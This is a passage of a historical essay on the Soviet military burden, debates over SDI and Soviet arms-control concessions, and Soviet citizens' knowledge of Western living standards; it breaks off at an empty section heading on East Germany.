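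Lee estimated Soviet weapons output by taking the total output of the machinery industry and subtracting everything that went to civilian users. This is risky because a small error in the civilian figure can produce a larger one in the weapons figure. If machinery output is 100 and civilian use is 70, a 5 percent error in the civilian figure changes the weapons figure by almost 12 percent. But Soviet officials evidently thought the method could work. In a 1937 document from the Soviet archives, they worried that outsiders could use published industrial figures to calculate arms purchases in this way.

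Despite the bad feeling, Lee's range for 1980 includes the CIA's figure, and Harrison finds that Rosefielde's estimates are also close to it. They disagreed more about what the estimates implied. Rosefielde concluded that the United States was unprepared for war. Lee thought arms control was a mistake because the Soviet economy was already at its limit and only the United States could have increased its effort further.

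### The Konoplev report

A thirteen-page typed document, marked secret and dated January 1981, put Soviet defence spending in 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles. It was signed by Boris Konoplev, the party chief of the Perm region, a centre of the arms industry. Peter Wiles, a British economist known for his work on Soviet military spending, received an unsolicited photocopy in 1991 or 1992. Harrison subtracts construction, pensions and the rent of foreign bases, which international accounting rules would not count as current defence spending, leaving 138 billion rubles, or between 22 and 25 percent of GNP.

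No other source mentions the commission that supposedly produced the document, and many of the document's figures are suspiciously neat. Maintenance of the armed forces takes exactly 40 percent of the five-year total and weapons exactly 25, though a real budget of that complexity would be unlikely to divide so evenly. Harrison suspects that, if the document is genuine, the defence ministry gave Konoplev's staff only rough percentages and they calculated the ruble figures from those. He also cannot see what a forger would have gained. On four tests of authenticity, he gives the document 21 points out of 40, "about what one would get by tossing a coin".

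Gorbachev's memoirs offer some support for a higher figure, since he writes that on taking office he found military spending was 20 percent of GNP, not 6 percent. Harrison doubts that anyone would have given Gorbachev a figure as a share of GNP as early as 1985. Until better evidence turns up, 13 to 17 percent is the safer estimate, though the Konoplev report is a reason to keep an open mind about the top of the range.

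### Households got what was left

The output plan set how much cement, cloth or fuel the country would make, but it did not fully determine who would get it. Households, factories and the military competed for fuel and building materials. The military also competed with households for food and clothing, and with factories for machinery. The leadership divided output largely by setting two budgets in rubles, one for investment and one for the military, and civilians consumed the remainder. If output and investment stayed the same, another billion rubles of military purchases meant a billion less for households.

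Accelerating defence spending left too little for civilian needs in 1962, only a year after the party had promised its people the highest living standard in the world. According to Noren, the government raised meat prices by 30 percent, postponed scheduled income tax cuts, and reduced housing construction.

In its 1975 report the CIA tried to estimate what consumers had lost over the long run. It simulated a Soviet Union that had held defence to 6 percent of GNP from 1951 to 1971 and had moved the people and equipment this released mainly into industry and construction. Over the whole period households would have consumed an extra 418 billion rubles' worth of goods, slightly more than the country's GNP in 1971. The growth rate would have risen only from 6.1 to 6.4 percent a year. These results are rough, since the total gain in output fell by half when a different formula was used for how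 labour and capital combine. However, the simulation also used the low estimates of defence costs from before 1976, which would have made the burden look lighter than it was.

Arms spending should hurt living standards more than growth. If the military's share rises at the expense of consumption, people become poorer by that amount, but the economy can keep growing at the same rate. If it rises at the expense of investment, growth slows for a while and should then recover as the economy adjusts to a smaller capital stock. Harrison adds that the Soviet economy may have adjusted unusually badly because it found it hard to substitute capital for labour. But the defence burden was fairly stable, so even though it was heavy, it is a poor explanation for growth that declined over decades. Noren reports later CIA figures that put defence at 24 percent of GNP in 1951, 14 percent in 1959, and between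 14 and 16 percent from then until 1990.

The military's average share of GNP probably understates the damage to modern industry. In 1970 the armed forces took about 90 percent of the country's integrated circuits. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of briefing papers for the White House, estimated that the military was taking more than a quarter of all machinery output. The machinery industry also made refrigerators and the machines Gorbachev needed to re-equip Soviet factories. If arms purchases grew by 3 percent a year in the late 1980s and the economy grew slowly, the military would absorb nearly half of the growth in metals output and two-thirds of the growth in fuels.

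Cutting the military budget would not necessarily have fixed civilian industry. Greenslade argued that, besides first call on supplies, military plants had less interference from party officials and a customer who inspected the goods and could refuse them. A plant that moved to civilian production would have lost most of these advantages. The state could give the same priority to a few civilian projects, but it could not put every plant ahead of the others.

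### The bill for Eastern Europe

The Soviet Union also paid to keep its allies, and most of this cost was not counted as defence spending. It sent Eastern Europe oil, gas and raw materials that it could have sold on the world market. In return it took machinery and consumer goods, often of such poor quality that they would have sold in the West only at a steep discount. The arrangement became more expensive as the easily reached oil and gas ran out and more had to come from remote fields.

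The burden grew in the early 1980s. After the rise of Solidarity, the independent Polish trade union, and the imposition of martial law in 1981, Moscow paid for large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria. East European growth fell from about 3.2 percent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 percent in the first half of the 1980s, leaving the allies less able to cover their own costs. At a summit of the communist trading bloc in 1984, the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, warned them to meet their economic responsibilities, and the final document required them to supply the Soviet Union with the products it needed. The CIA estimated that the cost of the Soviet Union's position in the world more than doubled between 1970 and 1982. The party's Central Committee put foreign aid alone at 2 percent of output at the start of the 1980s.

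Competition with the West accounted for only part of this cost. Moscow wanted Eastern Europe as a buffer against NATO, but it might well have wanted obedient neighbours even without a rival. The rivalry did make it harder for Moscow to let these countries leave the Soviet camp, because they could then join the Western one.

### Did the arms race push the economy past its limits?

There is a popular story in which the United States spent the Soviet Union into the ground. Harrison sets out a careful version of it, based on a model by the economist Murray Wolfson. A Soviet government has to meet three minimum requirements from one national output:

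- enough investment to replace worn-out buildings and machines;
- enough consumption to keep people loyal and working;
- enough military force to deter an attack.

The Soviet government must spend at least enough to maintain its factories, keep the cooperation of its people and defend the country. American military spending determines the minimum for defence. If the American economy grows faster than the Soviet one and American military spending rises with it, the Soviet military requirement grows faster than Soviet output. Eventually the three minimums add up to more than the country produces. The government must then let its factories decay, lose the cooperation of its people or leave itself open to attack.

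A hypothetical example shows how slowly this works. An economy's military requirement starts at 15 percent of output and grows by 3 percent a year, while output grows by 2 percent. After twenty years the requirement is about 18 percent of output, and the rest of output has still grown, by 1.8 percent a year instead of 2. If investment and consumption together need at least 82 percent of output, the combined requirements exceed output in the nineteenth year. In 1985 the CIA thought that the modernisation Soviet planners intended could raise military costs by as much as 4 percent a year while the economy grew by perhaps 2. At those rates the example economy would reach its limit in under ten years.

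In this model, the population's welfare constrains the ruler only when it falls to the minimum. Above that, the ruler responds to a stronger rival by spending more on arms and leaving less for households. This pressure to perform would have made Soviet citizens worse off even if their welfare had never come near the minimum.

Harrison does not think the model explains the Soviet collapse. Limits of this kind are seldom sharp, because people and planners can usually find substitutes for things that had seemed essential. Between 1941 and 1944, Germany tripled its war production despite heavy bombing. It built new factories faster than the bombs destroyed them, while its civilians made do with less.

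Soviet military spending also followed American spending much less closely than the model requires. American spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than a quarter between 1968 and 1973 as the Vietnam War wound down, while Soviet spending rose. Then, from about 1975, Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing for roughly a decade, even though an American build-up began in the late 1970s. CIA analysts did not notice this plateau until the early 1980s. Technical trouble with new weapons probably caused some of it. But a draft report for NATO, included in the 1985 papers, argued that the plateau had lasted too long and affected too many kinds of weapon to be an accident, since the leadership could have kept older models in production. According to the draft, Soviet leaders had more likely chosen to slow down, partly because the economy was doing badly and partly because they had caught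 up with the United States in strategic weapons.

If that is right, the burden was already affecting decisions under Brezhnev, although the CIA had reported in 1975 that Soviet leaders did not act as though cost mattered much. Soviet leaders had more choice than the model allows. They could decide that their existing forces were good enough, and production was already so high that they still got thousands of new tanks and aircraft. The spending figures do not show that the government had to match every American increase. Noren finds that Soviet military spending accelerated again between 1985 and 1987, before Gorbachev cut it, but leaves open how much the American build-up contributed to the acceleration.

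The timing of the collapse is the most serious problem for the arms-race explanation. In the late 1980s Gorbachev decided that the country needed less military force for deterrence, which left more resources for investment and consumption. According to the model, this should have relieved the economy, but it began to collapse in 1990. Noren blames lower world energy prices after 1985, the Chernobyl disaster, bad harvests and, above all, badly designed reforms that wrecked central planning before markets could replace it.

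## Did the Strategic Defense Initiative force Soviet concessions?

Soviet documents suggest that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) delayed arms agreements more than it produced them, although a popular account credits it with breaking Soviet resistance. Reagan announced the American programme, which the press soon called Star Wars, on 23 March 1983. It threatened to move the arms race into lasers, sensors and fast computers, where the Soviet Union was weak, and it alarmed Soviet leaders. The documents also suggest that the Soviet weapons industry was one of the first to benefit from SDI.

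### Why a shield looked dangerous

Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A team of experts then drew up a five-year research plan costing $25 billion. Its ideas included lasers in orbit, particle beams and an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Yonas led the panel that studied the beam weapons and became SDI's first chief scientist. He recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that all these weapons needed many scientific advances.

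Each superpower deterred the other by being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and even an imperfect defence could undermine that ability. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 90. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 910 warheads get through, so the shield is almost useless. If the United States attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the Soviet Union can retaliate with only 100, and the shield stops all but ten. Soviet planners therefore saw the shield as part of a plan to strike first. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that American intelligence analysts had reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences. The two countries had signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 to limit such defences.

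Soviet officials also worried that the United States would use SDI's lasers to attack. Westwick (2008) argues in *The strategic offense initiative?* that historians have neglected this fear. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that lasers in space could carry out a disarming first strike "practically instantly". Two American analysts had calculated a month earlier that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn cities within minutes. Physicists advising the State Department thought such attacks were possible but much less effective than nuclear ones, and American officials saw little reason to negotiate about them. The officials assured Moscow that SDI was purely defensive, but Gorbachev had already written that neither side could rely on the other's good intentions.

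### The case that SDI broke Soviet confidence

SDI could be effective without working if it convinced Soviet leaders that they were about to enter a contest they could not afford and would lose, and they gave up existing weapons to avoid it. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, thought it "may well have pushed them over the edge" and might have done more than anything else to promote reform inside the Soviet Union.

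The best evidence that the Strategic Defense Initiative forced Soviet concessions comes from Gorbachev. A few days before he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he told the Politburo that without an agreement the country would be drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength". He said the Soviet Union would lose because it was already at its limit. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* takes these words from the notes of Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, and publishes them with a Soviet briefing paper for the meeting. According to the briefing paper, the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences because its components, including small, fast computers, were of poor quality.

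Some participants' recollections also suggest that the Soviet fear of SDI was real. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wrote that Soviet negotiators and military experts were convinced the Americans would deploy weapons in space by 1990. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had believed the United States already had a successful SDI technology. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers whether they should stop being so afraid of SDI and said they had to overcome their "obsession with it", which he probably would not have needed to say if they had only been pretending to fear it.

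However, the arms race Gorbachev described to the Politburo was wider than SDI, and the briefing paper as a whole was less alarming than its most quoted lines. According to the paper, the two countries were about equal in ground-based missile defence, and full-scale deployment of space-based systems was not expected until after 2010. It also said that its information about American weapons might be exaggerated.

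The memoirs and interviews conflict too. Velikhov called the idea that SDI mattered to the Soviet collapse "a kind of a historic injustice", and his colleague Roald Sagdeev called it "nonsense". Both men had advised Gorbachev, so they had reason to prefer an account that credited Soviet reformers and scientists. Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry and later joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, had the opposite bias. He thought Gorbachev had surrendered to the Americans, but he too called SDI "a bluff and a myth" and said Gorbachev had used it as a pretext.

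### What the weapons industry asked for

Podvig relies mainly on papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, an engineer who helped coordinate arms control policy in the Central Committee's defence industry department. They show that SDI at first had little effect on Soviet weapons policy. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, scheduled about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none on a subject that could be linked to Reagan's plan.

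The commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry officials, chaired by Velikhov, to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet scientists had good reason to be sceptical, since they had spent much of the 1970s developing powerful lasers for missile defence. The government had ended that programme in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy a warhead.

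Despite this judgement, internal reports also recommended further research on beam weapons, which probably helped the industry argue for more money. M.I. Gerasev, who worked at a Moscow institute that studied the United States, remembered "zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms" and rushed to propose projects. Leaders who doubted that missile defence was wise had no alternative to the industry's plan.

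On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two very large research programmes, which historians call the symmetric response because they resembled SDI:

- D-20 covered ground-based defences. It included the system already under construction around Moscow, two successors to it, and short-range interceptors to protect missile silos.
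- SK-1000 covered space. It included anti-satellite lasers, interceptors and space mines, as well as research on weapons that could hit the ground from orbit.

The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered missile defence. The decision did not commit anyone to building one.

Much of this predated SDI, including the Moscow system and the main space weapons, which dated from the 1970s. SK-1000 also took in almost every Soviet launcher and satellite project, including the Mir space station, probably because an anti-SDI label made it easier to get resources. Podvig concludes that the response placed no measurable extra strain on the economy. Most of its new projects existed only on paper, and the most expensive ones would have gone ahead anyway.

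He may be right, but the evidence on costs is the weakest part of the record. Podvig himself distrusts Soviet figures for individual programmes and judges their scale by what the industry built and tested. Makhmut Gareev, the general who had wanted a crash programme in microelectronics, later claimed that the Soviet Union had spent "tens of times more" on weapons of this kind than the United States. If so, it had spent much of that money before Reagan's speech.

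### Geneva and Reykjavik

Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when American intermediate-range missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. In November 1984 the two governments agreed to resume them, with parallel talks on space weapons, long-range weapons and intermediate-range missiles. When Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev dwelt on weapons that could strike from space. He also discovered that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Two months later Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century and banning weapons in space. The Soviet General Staff had drafted the plan, partly because the Soviet Union would have kept its advantage in conventional forces if nuclear weapons were abolished.

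At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and he stopped insisting that British and French weapons be counted. In return, he wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and the United States to confine SDI testing to the laboratory. Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) recount in *The Reykjavik File* that Reagan offered to share the technology and Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. By the last session they were discussing the elimination of nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not accept the limit on testing. Gorbachev said, "It's laboratory or goodbye," and the meeting ended without an agreement.

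Yonas thinks neither Gorbachev's demand to confine SDI to the laboratory for ten years nor Reagan's refusal was necessary, because the program had enough unsolved problems to keep its scientists there that long anyway. He suspects that Gorbachev was more worried about Baklanov, whose industry was preparing to launch a prototype laser weapon of its own. No document shows that Gorbachev had the launch in mind at Reykjavik, and it was still seven months away. But Podvig finds that Soviet leaders wanted limits on the American program partly because they doubted they could stop their own industry from building a Soviet version. An agreement with Washington would have given them a reason to refuse Baklanov.

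Two days after Reykjavik, Gorbachev reported to the Politburo (Politburo of the CC CPSU 1986). He said that the Americans were wrong to think they could exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race, and that defence funding should not be touched. He also insisted on "only the package", meaning that Moscow would agree to no cuts without limits on SDI. Yegor Ligachev, another senior member, said he had considered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles but decided against it. The record does not suggest that SDI had frightened the leadership into giving way, although Gorbachev was talking to colleagues whose support he needed. He also told the meeting how an agreement would have helped the country's economic development, adding that "this is the main thing".

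### The laser that Gorbachev no longer wanted

The prototype Baklanov's industry was preparing was called Skif-DM. The Skif programme had begun in 1976 to put a laser in orbit that could destroy satellites. By 1984 it had produced no hardware, because no suitable laser existed. Under the decisions of July 1985, the industry had to fly something as early as 1986, even if only a mock-up. Skif-DM was 37 metres long, weighed about 80 tons, and carried a targeting radar, a low-power laser and a set of targets to release and track.

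After Reykjavik, the Soviet leadership could hardly campaign against weapons in space while testing weapon components there. In February 1987 a state commission cancelled the tracking experiment and another that would have simulated firing a laser. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May 1987 the new Energia rocket worked well, but a guidance error left its payload, Skif-DM, pointing the wrong way when it fired its engines, and it fell into the Pacific. Work on Skif-DM's successor had stopped by September. Podvig thinks the failure may have saved Moscow from a serious diplomatic setback.

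### Decoys instead of lasers

On 14 October 1986, the Politburo also asked the defence ministry and the weapons industry for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. Two programmes went to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. One, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), concentrated on getting missiles past the shield:

- Faster-burning engines would give the defence less time to hit a missile while it was climbing.
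- Rotation and heat-absorbing coatings would make it harder for a laser to burn through a missile's skin.
- Decoys and manoeuvring warheads would confuse the defence later in the flight.
- A heavy missile with eight separate second stages would split into many targets while its engines were still burning.

The other, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the shield's satellites with rockets launched from the ground or from aircraft. Most of these projects relied on technology that Soviet factories already understood. This asymmetric response suited a country that lagged in computing, because it called for making American lasers and computers fail rather than building better ones.

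Soviet estimates put Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of the cost of D-20 and less than 1 percent of the cost of SK-1000, the two symmetric programmes. The comparison exaggerates the saving, since SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme and Kontseptsiya-R covered only half of the asymmetric response. Still, the difference is so large that the asymmetric response was almost certainly much cheaper.

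The Soviet Union never put the Protivodeystviye measures into effect. They were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles that could have used them was not due until the mid-1990s. In 1987, the plans gave the leadership some assurance that it could cut its missiles without leaving the country exposed.

### Untying the package

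On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles without any limits on SDI, a deal the Politburo had rejected four months earlier. One popular explanation credits the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had recently returned from internal exile and publicly urged Gorbachev that month to stop tying arms cuts to SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, give more weight to a memorandum that Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote on 25 February. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics, saying that if Gorbachev wanted a major treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still president, he first had to sign a smaller one quickly. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987 2019* (2019) finds it surprising that Yakovlev did not argue from Soviet security or the connection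 with SDI.

Savranskaya and Blanton say that fear of SDI had faded by then. They credit sceptical scientists such as Velikhov and Sagdeev and, perhaps more importantly, the trust that had grown out of two summits. Podvig gives more of the credit to the countermeasures. The timing is a problem for his explanation, because the Defence Council did not see the finished programmes until five months after Gorbachev untied the package. But a Soviet memorandum of 27 January 1987 had already described many of the countermeasures, and even covered a scenario in which both sides halved their missiles and the United States then abandoned every treaty. The engineers' ideas were therefore available when Gorbachev made his decision, although Yakovlev did not use them.

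Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. When Reagan said that the United States intended to deploy SDI, Gorbachev told him to go ahead. "I think you're wasting money," he said. "I don't think it will work."

Podvig thinks Moscow effectively dropped the issue at this summit. Westwick disagrees. The Soviet Union tested an X-ray laser in late 1987, and Gorbachev was still complaining about weapons that could strike the earth from space when Reagan visited Moscow in May 1988. Soviet negotiators in the talks on long-range weapons did not drop the link with SDI until 1989. By then the United States had cut the programme and turned from lasers to small interceptor rockets, which could not attack targets on the ground. If Westwick is right, the Soviet Union relaxed partly because SDI had become less threatening, and not only because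 it had found an answer to it.

### Did SDI produce the concessions?

Advocates of SDI believe the Soviet Union returned to the talks to stop the program, offered deep cuts at Reykjavik to get rid of it, and accepted American terms when that failed. Reagan saw part of this himself, complaining in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, that the Soviet package focused on "killing" SDI. In a 2013 working paper with the same title as his article, Podvig concedes that Soviet behaviour was consistent with fear of American technology.

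The details fit the advocates' account less well. Soviet planners did not seriously consider SDI until about 1985, after their government had agreed to return to the talks. Soviet negotiators went back with much the same positions on missiles that they had held in 1983, although a government desperate to stop SDI would probably have offered more. At Reykjavik, the dispute over SDI prevented an agreement on cuts that both leaders wanted. Gorbachev made his largest concessions in 1987, after he had stopped asking for anything on SDI in return. Soviet fear of SDI was fading by then, so surrender to it, as an advocate might describe these concessions, would be an odd explanation.

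The American Pershing II missile is more likely than SDI to have influenced the INF Treaty. Unlike SDI, Pershing IIs were actually deployed, in West Germany from late 1983, and Gorbachev described them as "a gun pressed to our temple". To secure a treaty that eliminated them, he accepted larger cuts than the United States made and gave up the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet side had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre minimum. His defence minister called giving up the Oka a "state crime". In May 1987, after a young West German landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, Gorbachev took the opportunity to replace the minister.

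SDI may still have made Gorbachev more eager to reach an agreement before a new kind of arms race began. Podvig finds no sign in the documents that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI, but Kataev's papers come from one official in a single department. They are good evidence of what the weapons industry wanted, but weaker evidence of Gorbachev's fears. The General Staff's archives remain closed, so it is hard to know how seriously its officers took SDI or whether they trusted the countermeasures.

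### A threat needs an interpreter

An outside threat can discipline a ruler only if someone tells him how serious it is and how to respond. In the Soviet Union, the people who gave this advice were often the ones who would build the response. They answered SDI with projects they already had, and nothing in the July 1985 decision required them to work more efficiently. SDI put pressure on the Soviet Union to perform, but that pressure rewarded the weapons industry for requesting projects rather than for its results.

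Scientists outside the industry gave better advice, partly because Velikhov and his colleagues were in close contact with American scientists who studied SDI. But their advice took a long time to have an effect. The leadership approved the D-20 and SK-1000 programmes after Velikhov's commission had reached its sceptical conclusion. Holloway finds very little technical criticism of SDI in the Reykjavik papers, and Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had not paid more attention to its American critics. The advice had more influence once Gorbachev had arms talks to protect and a cheaper alternative to the industry's plan.

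SDI was also a poor test of the Soviet system because the country could answer it with things it already did well. Matching the conventional weapons that worried Soviet generals was harder because it required better microelectronics. If SDI had forced Soviet leaders to ask whether they were spending their money well, they should have asked when they feared SDI most. Podvig finds that the efficiency of military spending and the idea of moving resources to civilian industry did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988, after the leaders had made the main decisions about SDI.

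## What did Soviet citizens know of Western living standards, and what did they make of it?

By the late 1970s many Soviet citizens knew that people in the West lived better than they did, but few knew much about how Westerners lived. Soviet citizens were unhappy about shortages and tended to blame bad management at home. Their discontent cost the state a good deal of money and labour, though much of that cost would probably have arisen even without a richer rival for comparison.

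### How far behind were Soviet households?

In 1976 Soviet living standards were about a third of the American level, a little under half of the French and West German levels, just over half of the British and Japanese levels, and about two-thirds of the Italian level. The economist Gertrude Schroeder based these estimates on a United Nations project that compared consumption across countries and a similar study of the Soviet Union and the United States. *The Quality of Life in the Soviet Union*, a conference report (Ellison, Johnson and Raynes, 1984), summarises her findings.

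The gap was much wider for some kinds of consumption than for others.

| Category | Soviet level per head, mid-1970s |
|---|---|
| Food, drink and tobacco | 50 to 70 percent of Western levels |
| Clothing and footwear | 46 to 81 percent of Western levels |
| Health care | about a third of US, French and West German spending |
| Housing | less than a fifth of US spending |
| Education | higher than in every country compared except the US |

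Soviet people got 46 percent of their calories from bread and potatoes and 8 percent from meat and fish, compared with 22 and 20 percent for Americans. About one Soviet family in twenty owned a car, and one urban family in seven had a telephone. Schroeder thought her estimates probably overstated Soviet living standards, because they could not fully account for drab clothes or hours spent in queues. Moscow had between a quarter and a third as many shops as New York, Chicago or Los Angeles.

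Figures for household appliances are less consistent. The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* reports that 55 percent of Soviet households had a washing machine in 1981, against 74 percent of American ones. It also reports that 65 percent of Soviet households had a refrigerator, which looks too low. The CIA's *Consumer Frustrations and the Soviet Regime* (1979) reports that the share of families with a refrigerator rose from 4 percent in 1960 to 62 percent in 1975, and such rapid growth is unlikely to have almost stopped after that. *An Inquiry into the Living Standards of the Soviet People*, by the Chinese scholar Li Yinan, gives 82 refrigerators per 100 households for 1979, which fits the trend better.

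Li argues that Western comparisons generally understate how well Soviet people lived. At official exchange rates, an American factory worker in 1984 earned almost seven times as much as a Soviet one. But Soviet rents and bus fares were very low, health care and education were free, and food prices hardly rose. Meat consumption per head rose from 40 percent of the American level in 1960 to 55 percent in 1983. Li also imagines a Moscow couple who receive a 60-square-metre flat after seven and a half years on a waiting list. At New York prices the flat would be worth $160,000, so Li credits the couple with a hidden income of $1,800 a month.

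This is a good objection to comparing wages, but Schroeder compared consumption, and her figures already included housing, health care and education. New York prices are also a poor guide to the value of a Moscow flat. By Li's own account, Soviet people in 1987 had only about as much living space as Americans and West Europeans had in the 1960s. Li has a stronger case on health care, because Soviet medical staff were badly paid and comparing spending therefore exaggerates the gap in treatment. But plentiful doctors could not make up for chronic shortages of drugs and equipment.

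### Who listened to foreign radio?

Millions of Soviet citizens heard about the West from foreign radio. The main stations were the US government's Voice of America (VOA), the BBC, West Germany's Deutsche Welle, and Radio Liberty, an American station that concentrated on Soviet affairs. *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007) estimates the percentage of Soviet adults who heard each station in an average week.

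| Years | VOA | BBC | Radio Liberty | Deutsche Welle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | 19 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 1975–76 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1977–78 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 1979–80 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Many people listened to more than one station, so the columns cannot be added together. For most of the 1980s, about a quarter of adults heard at least one Western station each week. The share fell from 25.6 percent in 1985 to 18.9 percent in 1986, as Soviet newspapers and television became livelier under Gorbachev. In 1989 it was back to about 25 percent, or more than 50 million people.

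Western researchers could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so those at Radio Liberty interviewed Soviet citizens visiting the West. These travellers were more educated and more urban than the Soviet population as a whole. A computer simulation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology corrected for this, essentially by giving less weight to overrepresented groups.

For example, suppose 80 percent of the travellers have a secondary education, and 40 percent of that group listen to Western radio, compared with 10 percent of the less educated travellers. The raw audience estimate is then 34 percent. If only 30 percent of the whole population has a secondary education, the adjusted estimate is 19 percent.

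The adjustment cannot correct for differences within a group. A young engineer whom the authorities allowed to visit Paris may have been more loyal than other young engineers, or more curious about the world. Detailed Soviet population statistics were also scarce, which made it hard to choose the right weights.

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, sociologists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences questioned 6,365 people in six large cities and found that 27 percent listened to Western radio every week and another 35 percent occasionally. In his *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute*, Parta points out that the weekly figure is close to the travellers' estimates for those years, which ran from 20 to 26 percent. The match is a little weaker than it looks because the Academy surveyed only cities, where people listened more, but some people probably hid their listening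 from a Soviet interviewer.

The surveys differed on why people listened. About 69 percent of the Academy's listeners gave music and entertainment as a reason, compared with about 20 percent of the travellers. Parta thinks the travellers included too few ordinary young people. The Voice of America drew part of its large audience with music, but news also mattered. Among the Academy's listeners, 45 percent wanted news and information, and 38 percent wanted to understand their own country better.

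### Exhibitions, parcels and the party's own praise

In the summer of 1959 an American exhibition in Moscow displayed a fully equipped kitchen, and Vice President Richard Nixon and Khrushchev argued in front of it about which system served people better. The United States kept sending exhibitions, with American guides who talked to the visitors. According to the CIA, someone in Tashkent wrote in the visitors' book, "we have seen capitalism rotting, but it smells good." Other visitors told the guides to come back in ten or twenty years, when, they said, the Soviet Union would have solved its problems.

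Western goods arrived through trade, the black market and parcels from relatives who had emigrated. They were usually better than Soviet goods, and people came to assume that anything Western was better. Soviet cinemas showed a limited selection of Western films, and some people in the western borderlands could pick up foreign television. Few people other than officials saw the West for themselves, because they needed the state's permission to go. One man who visited an American supermarket used a whole roll of film there and said it was like a museum for food.

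Emigrants' letters also made official propaganda harder to believe. At a public lecture in Leningrad in 1978, someone asked why Jews who moved to the United States found such good jobs if unemployment there was as bad as the newspapers said.

The party spread some of this favourable news itself. According to Nettleton's *Comrade Consumer* (2006), officials between 1957 and 1969 praised Western technology and goods in speeches, newspapers and exhibitions to show people what the Soviet future would look like. The authorities also tolerated complaints about consumer goods, which let people express some discontent safely. Nettleton argues that the strategy backfired because people accepted the picture of a comfortable modern life but stopped believing that the Soviet system was the best way to get it.

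### What people made of it

Surveys of Soviet travellers found that people knew little about everyday life in the West and had mixed feelings about it. They were strongly dissatisfied with conditions at home, but they blamed the people in charge for running the Soviet system badly and did not necessarily want to live as Westerners did. Many coped by withdrawing into private life, and they took pride in the Soviet Union's power abroad.

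The CIA's 1979 report claimed that Soviet citizens were comparing their lives with those of other peoples "as never before", but people could know that Americans were richer without knowing much else about them. An emigrant from Azerbaijan told the Americans that everyone there, down to the lowest-paid worker, knew that living standards were much higher in the West, but that people knew nothing about Western welfare programmes. Many Soviet citizens thought of the West as a place where people could earn a lot but could also lose everything, and they saw secure jobs, cheap housing and free medical care as advantages of their own system.

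People blamed shortages on lazy workers, corrupt shop managers and privileged officials. They also resented foreign aid. A Moscow taxi driver told an American diplomat that meat disappeared from the shops whenever the Soviet Union got involved overseas. Most people underestimated how much the military cost them, but they were so afraid of war that they would probably have accepted the cost had they known it. In this respect the rivalry protected the leadership, since fear of the West helped to excuse military spending, one of the main reasons households had so little.

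People also compared their lives with those in places nearer than the United States. The wife of a Soviet diplomat said that people were "enraged" that East Europeans lived better than they did. Estonians thought they could have matched Finland if their republic had been allowed to keep what it produced. Villagers compared themselves with people in the nearest city. Comparisons with the next town or Poland could make people just as angry as comparisons with America, and the Soviet leadership would have faced them even if the West had been poor.

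Even emigrants did not always judge Soviet life by Western standards. The Wilson Quarterly article describes a survey of emigrants from poor Soviet families. Sixty percent had bought no fruit in winter, yet 28 percent called their old diet "satisfactory". The article suggests that they had low expectations or did not know what they might have bought elsewhere. They were much less tolerant about clothing, which 67 percent called an acute problem.

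Most of this evidence comes from emigrants, travellers and conversations with diplomats, so it shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each view was. It is also hard to tell whether foreign radio changed anyone's mind. In *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*, Parta credits the stations with helping to form democratic attitudes, but accepts that a correlation between listening and such attitudes does not prove this. People who already disliked the system had more reason to tune in. He allows that, before Gorbachev relaxed censorship, the broadcasts may have done little more than reinforce the views of the one urban adult in eight who was already highly critical.

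### A test in East Germany

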